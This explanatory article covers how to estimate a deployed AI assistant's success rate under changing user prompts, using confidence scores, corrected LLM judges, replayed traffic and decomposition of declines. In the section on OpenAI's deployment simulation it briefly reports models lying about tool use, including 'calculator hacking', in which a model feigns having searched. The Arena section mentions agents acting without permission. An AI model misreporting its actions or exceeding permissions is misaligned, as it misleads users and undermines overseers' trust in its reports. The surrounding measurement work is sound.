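A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and answers with low probabilities are more likely to be wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use this kind of signal to estimate accuracy on new data without grading it. Their method, average thresholded confidence, was designed for classifiers. Applied to the accounting assistant, it would work like this:

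1. Give each of the 1,000 graded answers from January a confidence score.
2. Find the threshold that 820 of the scores exceed, because the assistant succeeded on 820 of the prompts.
3. Score June's ungraded answers. If 71% of them exceed the same threshold, the estimated success rate is 71%.

Some of the 820 answers above the threshold may be wrong, and some answers below it may be correct. The estimate of 820 correct answers is accurate as long as these two groups remain equal in size.

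Estimates based on the model's confidence sometimes miss a drop in success. After the change in the refund period, for example, the frozen assistant gives the old answer as confidently as before, so the estimate stays the same even though that answer is now wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without assumptions that determine the new right answers, even with complete knowledge of the old inputs and answers and of the new inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

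Assuming that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift isn't enough to estimate the success rate. Suppose 80% of faults are in customers' browsers and 20% are on the company's servers. Everyone with a browser fault writes "the page won't load". Half of those with a server fault write the same thing, and the other half paste in a server error code. The assistant tells everyone who writes "the page won't load" to clear their cache and everyone who pastes in a code to wait, so it is right 90% of the time.

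One week, the share of messages with an error code rises from 10% to 30%. Under covariate shift, a given message still comes from the same fault as often as before, and the assistant's success rate rises to 92%. Under label shift, servers are failing more often and now cause 60% of faults. Half of the affected customers write "the page won't load", and the success rate falls to 70%. The messages and the assistant's confidence are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which estimate is right is to check the actual faults.

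The method often works well when the new data are of a familiar kind. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text classifiers, and it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On naturally collected variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its best version's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It did much worse when the data contained new subtypes of the things the classifiers were trained to recognise, with average errors of about 7 to 18 points. A company would face a similar problem if its customers started making a new kind of request.

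The results for language models are less precise. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested nine small models on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. They measured each model's uncertainty at each token by entropy, which is high when the model gives many possible next tokens similar probabilities. A simple threshold on the highest entropy in each answer estimated accuracy with a median error of 8 points, two-thirds the size of the accounting assistant's 12-point fall.

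They also trained a small program to predict correctness from ten statistics about the entropy. When they trained it on an easy test and a very hard one, its average error on the other eight tests was 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. With two tests of medium difficulty, the error was 9 to 19 points. A company that tries this should therefore grade both easy and hard prompts for the training data.

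On real users' prompts, the method worked for only four of the nine models. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers in 11 categories, and the program predicted the grades for each category after training on the other ten. For those four models, the correlations between predictions and grades ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlation was not clearly different from zero. Even a high correlation shows only that the program can identify which categories are worse, not that it estimates the overall success rate correctly.

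*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that the average log-probability of the model's own tokens predicted success about as well as a program trained to predict it from the prompt alone when the prompts were familiar, and much better when they had shifted. The trained program learns which of the old prompts were easy, and according to the paper, that knowledge doesn't transfer when the prompts change.

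### A judge model corrected by human grades

A company can also use a judge model, a language model that grades answers, to assess every conversation. The share of answers that the judge passes is usually a biased estimate of the success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how the bias depends on the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails. In their example, these shares are 90% and 70%.

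If that judge graded the accounting assistant in January, it would pass 90% of the 82% of answers that are good and 30% of the 18% that are bad, or 79% overall. In June, it would pass 72%. The judge's pass rate would fall by 7 points, while the real success rate fell by 12. An imperfect judge with constant error rates shrinks every change in this way, so a company that relies on raw judge scores may underestimate how much its users' new prompts have lowered its model's success rate.

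Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with a small sample that people grade too:

**estimated success = judge's pass rate on all conversations + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample**

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 conversations from June. Staff grade a random 200 of them and pass 144 (72%), while the judge passes 148 of the same 200 (74%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is 2 points too high, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 72 − 2 = 70%. The human grades alone would give 72%. The adjusted estimate is lower because the sample happened to be slightly easier than June's conversations as a whole, since the judge passed 74% of the sample but 72% of all the conversations.

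A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its grades are less informative. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it like this:

**estimated success = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all conversations − judge's pass rate on the sample)**

When λ (lambda) is 1, this formula is the same as the first one, and when λ is 0, it doesn't use the judge. The method uses the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise.

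Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge helps:

**effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))**

Here n is the number of human grades, N is the total number of conversations, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. For a judge with the error rates above, ρ² is about 0.375 in June, so 200 human grades combined with the judge's grades give about the same precision as 316 human grades alone. If ρ² were 0.6, they would give the precision of about 485. The gain is useful but limited, and no number of judge grades can fully replace the human ones.

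Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human grades for each group of answers. If ρ² is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The judge will also look more accurate than it is if the people who write its instructions adjust them using the same conversations that later serve to correct it.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs a correction. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with high agreement on pass-or-fail grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) still produced false differences between groups about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One cause of such errors is a judge's preference for long answers. In a simulated example, one version of a writing tool was better by 1.5 points out of 25 but wrote shorter text. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions, while the corrected estimate put the better one 1.43 points ahead.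 The same bias could mislead a company over time if its users began to ask for shorter answers.

Recent tests suggest that judges still need this help. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged contests like those on LMArena and agreed with the human voters in 68% of cases. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste, since people also disagree about which of two answers is better.

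### Why old human grades are not enough

Prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the human-graded sample comes from a different mix of prompts. Grading one sample in January and reusing its correction every month would therefore take less grading but could give wrong estimates. In January, the judge passed 79.2% of answers and the true rate was 82%, so the correction was +2.8 points. Adding that to the judge's 72% pass rate for June gives 74.8%, which is almost 5 points too high.

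Lee and colleagues recommend an older correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's two rates directly:

**estimated success = (judge's pass rate + share of bad answers it fails − 1) / (share of good answers it passes + share of bad answers it fails − 1)**

For June, this gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.70, which is correct even though the two rates come from January. But the method assumes that the judge's rates stay the same when the prompts change. If errors are harder to spot in June's prompts and the judge fails only 50% of bad answers, it will pass 78% of all answers. The formula then gives 80%, and the company will think its assistant has hardly declined.

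Fiedler found differences of this kind between subjects. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler summarised the judge's quality as the sum of its two rates minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The judge scored 0.64 on mathematics questions and 0.18 on biology questions. If users moved from one subject to the other, corrections based on the old subject could be badly wrong.

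A new random sample in each period avoids the problem. The harmful-shift monitor by Zhang and colleagues also relies on a steady supply of human grades. The sample has to be random. If staff look at the first few failures and then search for similar ones, the standard formula no longer applies, because most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

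### Ratings, retries and abandoned conversations

User ratings cost nothing to collect, but they aren't a representative sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says that ratings often cover less than a few percent of conversations and that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave them.

Suppose 2% of the accounting assistant's satisfied customers leave a positive rating, 6% of dissatisfied customers leave a negative one, and no one else leaves a rating. When the assistant succeeds on 82% of requests, 60% of ratings are positive. When it succeeds on 70%, 44% are positive, so the share of positive ratings falls by more than the success rate does.

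A change in who uses the service can have the same effect even when the success rate doesn't decline. If success stays at 82% but the new customers complain more readily, so that 12% of dissatisfied customers now leave a rating, the positive share falls to 43%. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell this from a real fall in success to 70%.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes calculating the share of ratings that are positive for each topic, then weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. This helps if users rate some topics more often than others, for example if people with tax questions leave more ratings than people with password questions. The method relies on satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic being equally likely to leave a rating. They aren't in the earlier example, so reweighting by topic wouldn't remove the bias.

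Retries are ambiguous too. A user may repeat a prompt because the answer was wrong, or because they want another version of a letter. *How Many User Prompts are New?* (Dunlap, Lu and colleagues) reports that most repeated prompts on Arena come on the same day as the original, and that about 60% of those come from the same user. These users are mostly trying the same prompt on new pairs of models, so their repeats are weak evidence of whether the first answers were good. If more people who repeat prompts for reasons like this joined a service, its retry rate would rise even if its answers were as good as before.

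Abandoned conversations are even harder to interpret. Someone who asks where to find an invoice and then leaves has probably found it, while someone who leaves in the middle of a problem with a bank feed may have given up. As customers bring longer tasks, more of them will stop halfway for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as needing to look for a document. The company could check what an abandoned conversation usually means by counting how many customers who leave one contact a human agent within a day, and repeat the check whenever its customers change.

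These signals are more useful for choosing which conversations to read than for estimating the success rate. A sudden rise in retries about one feature is a good reason to grade some of those conversations, but those grades should not be added to the random sample.

### Test sets built from real traffic

AI companies also use real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method from OpenAI. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It measures misbehaviour rather than success, but OpenAI says the method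 could measure any property of a model in use.

For misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved were right in 7 of 13. Difficult prompts help find weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses affect users, because users don't send such prompts in the same proportions as the test set.

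Williams and colleagues also separated the error caused by using older prompts from the error caused by an imperfect simulation. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the estimate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, every estimate from the older prompts would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

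A company with an unchanged model can avoid the simulation error by grading the replies that users received. It still has to check which requests its sample leaves out. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, requests from other software and conversations with attached files. If the accounting company left out conversations with attachments, it would miss many requests that involve a ledger, which may be among the hardest.

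### How often does a test set need refreshing?

A test set may stay useful for more than a day even though about 75% of each day's prompts on Arena are unlike any from earlier days, because many new prompts may be of a familiar kind. Dunlap and colleagues counted two prompts as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.7, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. Two customers' requests for help with different invoices might both count as new by this measure, although the assistant needs the same skills for both.

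The share of new prompts also settled at around 70–80% during the eight months of the study. It therefore measures how varied people's requests are, and would stay high even if the mix never changed. This high share is a good reason not to test only with exact copies of old prompts, as is the finding that fewer than 1% of Arena's prompts appeared in popular public tests. But the share doesn't show when a test set becomes outdated.

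Evidence from WildChat suggests that old prompts can remain useful for years. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Missing kinds of request caused much larger errors than the age of the prompts did. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to work with tools, which WildChat's users rarely asked for.

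So the company should decide when to refresh its test set by checking how much of today's traffic the set still covers. If the share of hard prompts rises by one point a week from 20%, it will reach 60% after 40 weeks, and reweighting will have halved the effective size of the 1,000-prompt set. A new kind of request can make the set inadequate much sooner. Once 6% of prompts have no counterpart in the set, the success rate could lie anywhere in a 6-point range even before allowing for chance. That range is about as wide as the full margin of error from 1,000 grades. The 200 random conversations that staff grade each month to correct the judge can also go into the test set, so keeping it current needn't require extra grading.

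## How can one tell whether the model, the users or the grading changed?

The accounting assistant's success rate fell from 82% to 70% for a single reason, because only the mix of prompts changed. In real records, several things usually change at once. Suppose the mix again goes from 80% easy and 20% hard to half and half, but success on easy prompts also slips from 90% to 88%, and success on hard ones rises from 50% to 54%. The average then falls from 82% to 71%. One way to split this 11-point fall is to multiply each change by the average of the other quantity over the two months:

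- **effect of the mix** = sum over kinds of (change in share × average success) = −0.3 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.52 = −11.1 points
- **effect of success within kinds** = sum over kinds of (average share × change in success) = 0.65 × (−0.02) + 0.35 × 0.04 = +0.1 points

The averages are needed because the answer otherwise depends on which change comes first. If the mix changes first, it subtracts 12 points, and the new success rates then add 1 point. If the success rates change first, they subtract 0.8 points, because most prompts are still easy, and the new mix then subtracts 10.2. Neither order is more correct, and averaging the two gives −11.1 points for the mix and +0.1 for the success rates.

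The second effect includes changes in grading and prompts that have become harder without moving to another category, as well as changes in the model. A result near zero doesn't prove that none of these changed, because a worse model and a more lenient grader can cancel each other out. The figures are also subject to chance. With 100 graded hard prompts in each month, the rise from 50% to 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

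### Two methods for dividing up a decline

The calculation above needs a success rate for every kind of prompt in both months. If customers start asking about a new payroll feature in June, there is no January rate to compare. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing the two periods only on inputs that occur in both. If p is how common an input is in the first period and q is how common it is in the second, its weight in this shared set is proportional to:

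**p × q / (p + q)**

An input that is missing from either period gets a weight of zero. For the accounting assistant, the shared set is about 68% easy and 32% hard. The method then goes from January to June in three steps:

1. Keep January's success rates and move from January's mix to the shared one. Success falls from 82% to 77.3%. This step captures growth in hard prompts that were already familiar.
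2. Keep the shared mix and switch to June's success rates. Success falls from 77.3% to 77.2%.
3. Keep June's success rates and move from the shared mix to June's. Success falls from 77.2% to 71%. Prompts that are new or used to be rare have their effect here, so questions about payroll would count only in this step.

Steps 1 and 3 together give a mix effect of −10.9 points, close to the −11.1 from the simpler calculation. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between these two steps can be somewhat arbitrary, so a company shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 4.7 and 6.2 points.

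Real prompts seldom repeat, so one can't estimate p and q by counting. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell January prompts from June prompts. If the samples are the same size, each January prompt gets a weight proportional to the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from June, and each June prompt is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from January. Prompts that could have come from either month therefore get far more weight than those that obviously belong to their own month, which get almost none.

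The paper's main example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. A large first step would mean that Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, so reweighting the old training data might help. A large second step would mean that similar people are employed at different rates in the two states, so the model would need new data or additional variables. If the third step were large, the best remedy would be to survey the groups that are rare in West Virginia.

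The method assumes that the two periods overlap and that both contain enough graded cases. It also assumes that the model is fixed, so the second step measures concept drift in the strict sense. In a company's records, a software fault or a new grader would also affect the result of that step.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with cases that have more than two possible causes. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

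**a cause's share of the decline = the change in performance when that cause is added, averaged over every order in which the causes could be added**

With two causes, this is the same averaging that gave −11.1 and +0.1. Three causes have six possible orders, and the number of orders grows so quickly that long lists of causes require approximations. The method estimates the model's performance by reweighting the old data, so it doesn't require an experiment for each combination.

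However, the method relies on strong assumptions. The analyst must know which variables affect which others and have measured them all, and the causes must change independently of one another. Everything in the new data must also be something that could have occurred in the old data, so the method cannot be used for the payroll prompts.

The hardest requirement is probably knowing what affects what. Zhang and colleagues give an example where a shift in the inputs and a shift in the outcomes change a model's error by exactly the same amount, so one can't identify the cause from the size of the change. Analysts of the accounting assistant face this problem in a week of server outages. An analyst who assumes that faults cause customers' messages will blame the outages, while one who treats the messages as the starting point will blame a change in what customers write.

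### Checks that hold one thing fixed

A company can avoid many of these assumptions by running its own controlled comparisons. To check whether the model has changed, it can rerun a fixed set of prompts on a schedule, so that changes in what users ask can't affect the result. *ChatLog* (2023), an early public example, put the same questions from 21 existing tests to ChatGPT every month, and some of them every day.

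To check the grading, the company can keep its old answers and grade them again. Suppose staff passed 82% of the assistant's answers to the fixed set of prompts in January. In June, the company runs the prompts again and gives the graders both sets of answers, shuffled and without dates. They pass 86% of January's answers and 81% of June's. Grading has become 4 points more lenient, and the answers have become 5 points worse. Comparing June's 81% with the original 82% would have shown a drop of only one point.

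Old answers can also fail a second grading because the facts have changed. If the company has since cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, graders in June will reject a January answer that correctly said 30 days. This could be mistaken for stricter grading, so the company should store each answer with the policy that applied at the time.

Running the same prompts twice also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes the noise from differences in difficulty between two samples. Suppose 1,000 prompts are run again, and 80 answers go from right to wrong while 40 go from wrong to right. The success rate has dropped 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 prompts and success rates around 85%, the margin would be about 3.2 points.

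To check whether the users changed, the company can split its live results by kind of prompt and by cohort (customers who joined in the same period). The table shows the effect of each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Fixed prompts run again, old and new answers graded together | Old answers graded again | Live success within each kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse model or a fault in the service | New answers score lower | Same as before | Usually falls |
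| Different mix of prompts | No difference | Same as before | Same as before |
| Harder prompts within a kind | No difference | Same as before | Falls |
| Stricter grading | No difference | Score lower | Falls |

If the success rate within one kind of prompt has fallen, but results on the fixed prompts and the regraded answers haven't changed, users' prompts of that kind have most likely become harder. Comparing cohorts of customers can then show who is sending the harder prompts. If long-standing customers still succeed on 50% of hard prompts while new ones succeed on 40%, the new customers' hard prompts are probably more difficult.

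The fixed set of prompts can only reveal faults that affect those prompts. They also have to pass through the same software and servers as customers' requests, since a test on a separate copy of the model could miss a fault in the live service.

### The same prompts on two versions of ChatGPT

The best-known use of fixed prompts was a response to uncertainty about how OpenAI was updating its models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to reason step by step to decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

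GPT-4's June version mostly did not follow the instruction to reason. The average reply fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the decline came from the loss of the written reasoning.

The same study found that GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of opinion-survey questions between the March and June versions. Running the March version twice changed only 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so the versions differed by much more than chance variation.

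The results for programming depended on the grading. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an online judge as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The prompt had asked for code only, so the first measure is fair for a company whose software runs each reply automatically. The second is closer to what a person experiences when copying code from a chat window.

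Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that people had misread the study. They distinguish between a model's capability, which comes mostly from its long initial training, and its behaviour, which developers often adjust with cheaper further training. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. In their view, the study found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

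They also found that the original test of prime numbers was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), they got the opposite result. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so each did well on one set and badly on the other.

The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from the revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Answering "prime" every time would score 50%, so the March model can't have been doing that. But the new composites are easier than those chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor, who left out numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of all composites in the range tested have such a factor, and many are even. A model could score well by spotting these and calling everything else prime. The revised result is good evidence that the behaviour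 changed, but it doesn't show that either version of the model could reliably tell whether a difficult number is prime.

If a model's behaviour has changed but its capability remains, a differently worded prompt may restore the old behaviour. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, users whose old prompts have stopped working are still worse off in the meantime. Software built around those prompts may also break.

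Neither side's tests can show how many of the public's complaints in 2023 came from the update. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, sceptics favoured the explanation that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. That would be a change in the users' grading. Testing this explanation would require a record of what the same people asked, and how they rated the answers, before and after the update.

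### Faults that look like changes in users

Faults in the service can be hard to tell from changes in users because these faults often affect only some requests. One of the three bugs that Anthropic found in Claude's infrastructure in 2025 sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

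Anthropic didn't publish how much the success rate fell on those requests. If it fell by 20 points, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. At a success rate of 82%, a company would need more than 200,000 graded answers to get a margin of error as small as 0.16 points.

Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. In a comparison of cohorts, a fault like this could look as if some customers had started asking harder questions. Splitting the results by server and software version, as well as by cohort, would help to distinguish the two.

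Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Similar difficulties came up in 2026, when three changes to Claude Code made it worse. Anthropic explained that each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Staff use and internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide one of the bugs from staff. But Anthropic could quickly confirm that its API was unaffected. Because the API and Claude Code use the same weights, this suggested that the problem was in the product built around the model.

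OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its programming agent, Codex, is a rare published case in which a provider found that changes in use were probably part of the problem. Complaints had increased around the release of a new model in September 2025, although the company's main measures showed no decline. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team describe moving all OpenAI staff onto the same set-up as customers and removing more than 60 optional settings. They then evaluated different versions of the program, different types of hardware and two months of changes to the program's instructions.

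They found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The changes to the instructions did no harm.

The way people used Codex had also changed. When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues. OpenAI calls this compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance falls the more times a session is compacted. People were also connecting more external tools, although the average session length had stayed fairly steady. The team recommends simpler set-ups.

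Tibo and the team give no figures for how much each factor contributed, so it is unclear whether users or bugs mattered more. Compaction also falls partly into both categories. Users triggered it by continuing long conversations, but OpenAI had built the feature that encouraged them to do so, and the team later improved it. A company could test for changed use by replaying a sample of older, shorter sessions alongside recent ones through the same version of the product. If the older sessions still went well, changed use would be the more likely cause.

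### New labels and new grades at Arena

A change in measurement can make it look as if users have changed. In 2025, the share of prompts that LMArena labelled as "instruction following" fell sharply. LMArena traced most of the fall to its switch from Llama-3-70B to DeepSeek-V3 as the labelling model.

It had tested both against labels agreed by larger models. Of the prompts that the old labeller put in the category, 57% belonged there (its precision), and it found 89% of those that belonged (its recall). The new labeller's precision was 89% and its recall 70%. The share of prompts that a labeller puts in a category depends on both:

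**labelled share = true share × recall / precision**

The old labeller would therefore report about 1.57 times the true share and the new one about 0.79 times. Switching labellers would halve the reported share even if users sent the same prompts.

For hard prompts, the error is in the opposite direction. The same formula suggests that the new labeller marks about 20% more prompts as hard than the old one did. The old labeller marked 20% of prompts as hard in May 2024, and the new one would have marked about 24%, so roughly 4 points of the later rise to 37% may come from the change of labeller. This estimate is rough because the test set was small and a labeller's precision can change with the mix of prompts, but most of the rise remains after this correction.

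Relabelling the old prompts avoids such breaks. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its definition of coding prompts to exclude text that merely looked like code, and it also applied the new rule to past data, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena has also changed how it grades AI agents. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The new score counts every turn that can be judged. In October, Arena began using a judge model instead of simple rules to detect failed computer commands, and many models' positions shifted although the models had not changed.

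In November, Arena also changed how it measures misconduct by agents, such as taking actions without permission. The old method relied on users to object, but now judge models from several companies read each sampled session in full. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduce Arena's announcements, say that measured failure rates generally rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same. Someone who looked only at one model's failure rate before and after November might have concluded that the model had become less trustworthy.

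Prompts and grading can change together. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These chats had longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two new biases, as voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases. It did not correct for the new mix of prompts, so the rating of a model that was relatively weak on long coding questions could fall without any change in its answers.

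### Ratings that move when the model doesn't

Arena's ratings of models in head-to-head contests are also relative. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength π and predicts results like this:

**P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)**

Only the ratio between models' strengths matters, so the published scale needs a fixed point. In its analysis of ratings over time, LMArena kept an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 points. A model that beats Mixtral 64% of the time is about 100 points ahead, at 1214. If users begin to send more prompts that Mixtral handles badly, and the same model wins 70% of the time, its rating rises to about 1261. The fixed point makes ratings comparable, but they still depend on what users ask.

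Another problem with scores measured against the average competitor is that they fall whenever stronger models are added. In November 2026, Arena tied its agent scores to a set of established models to prevent this.

Retiring old models while prompts change can distort a leaderboard's ranking as well as its ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 contests between four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests were mostly of the first kind, and the rest shifted towards the second. When D took part throughout, the ratings reflected both halves. When D was removed halfway, the final ranking placed B and C too high and A and D too low.

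The reason is clearest with B and D. B's early wins over D still count, but the two are never compared on the tasks where B would usually lose. An old model that is good at what users now want can therefore look weaker than it is.

The simulation uses invented win rates, so it shows that such a distortion is possible but not how large it is on the real site. Singh and colleagues do show that the conditions for it exist there. Of the 243 public models they studied, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

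LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to mark retired models clearly. It disputed several other claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, including the estimated advantage from testing many versions of a model in private. It put that advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. But it didn't address the simulation of changing tasks.

Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but not for one that has no votes on the new kinds of prompt. To compare a retired model fairly with a current one, somebody has to run both on today's prompts.
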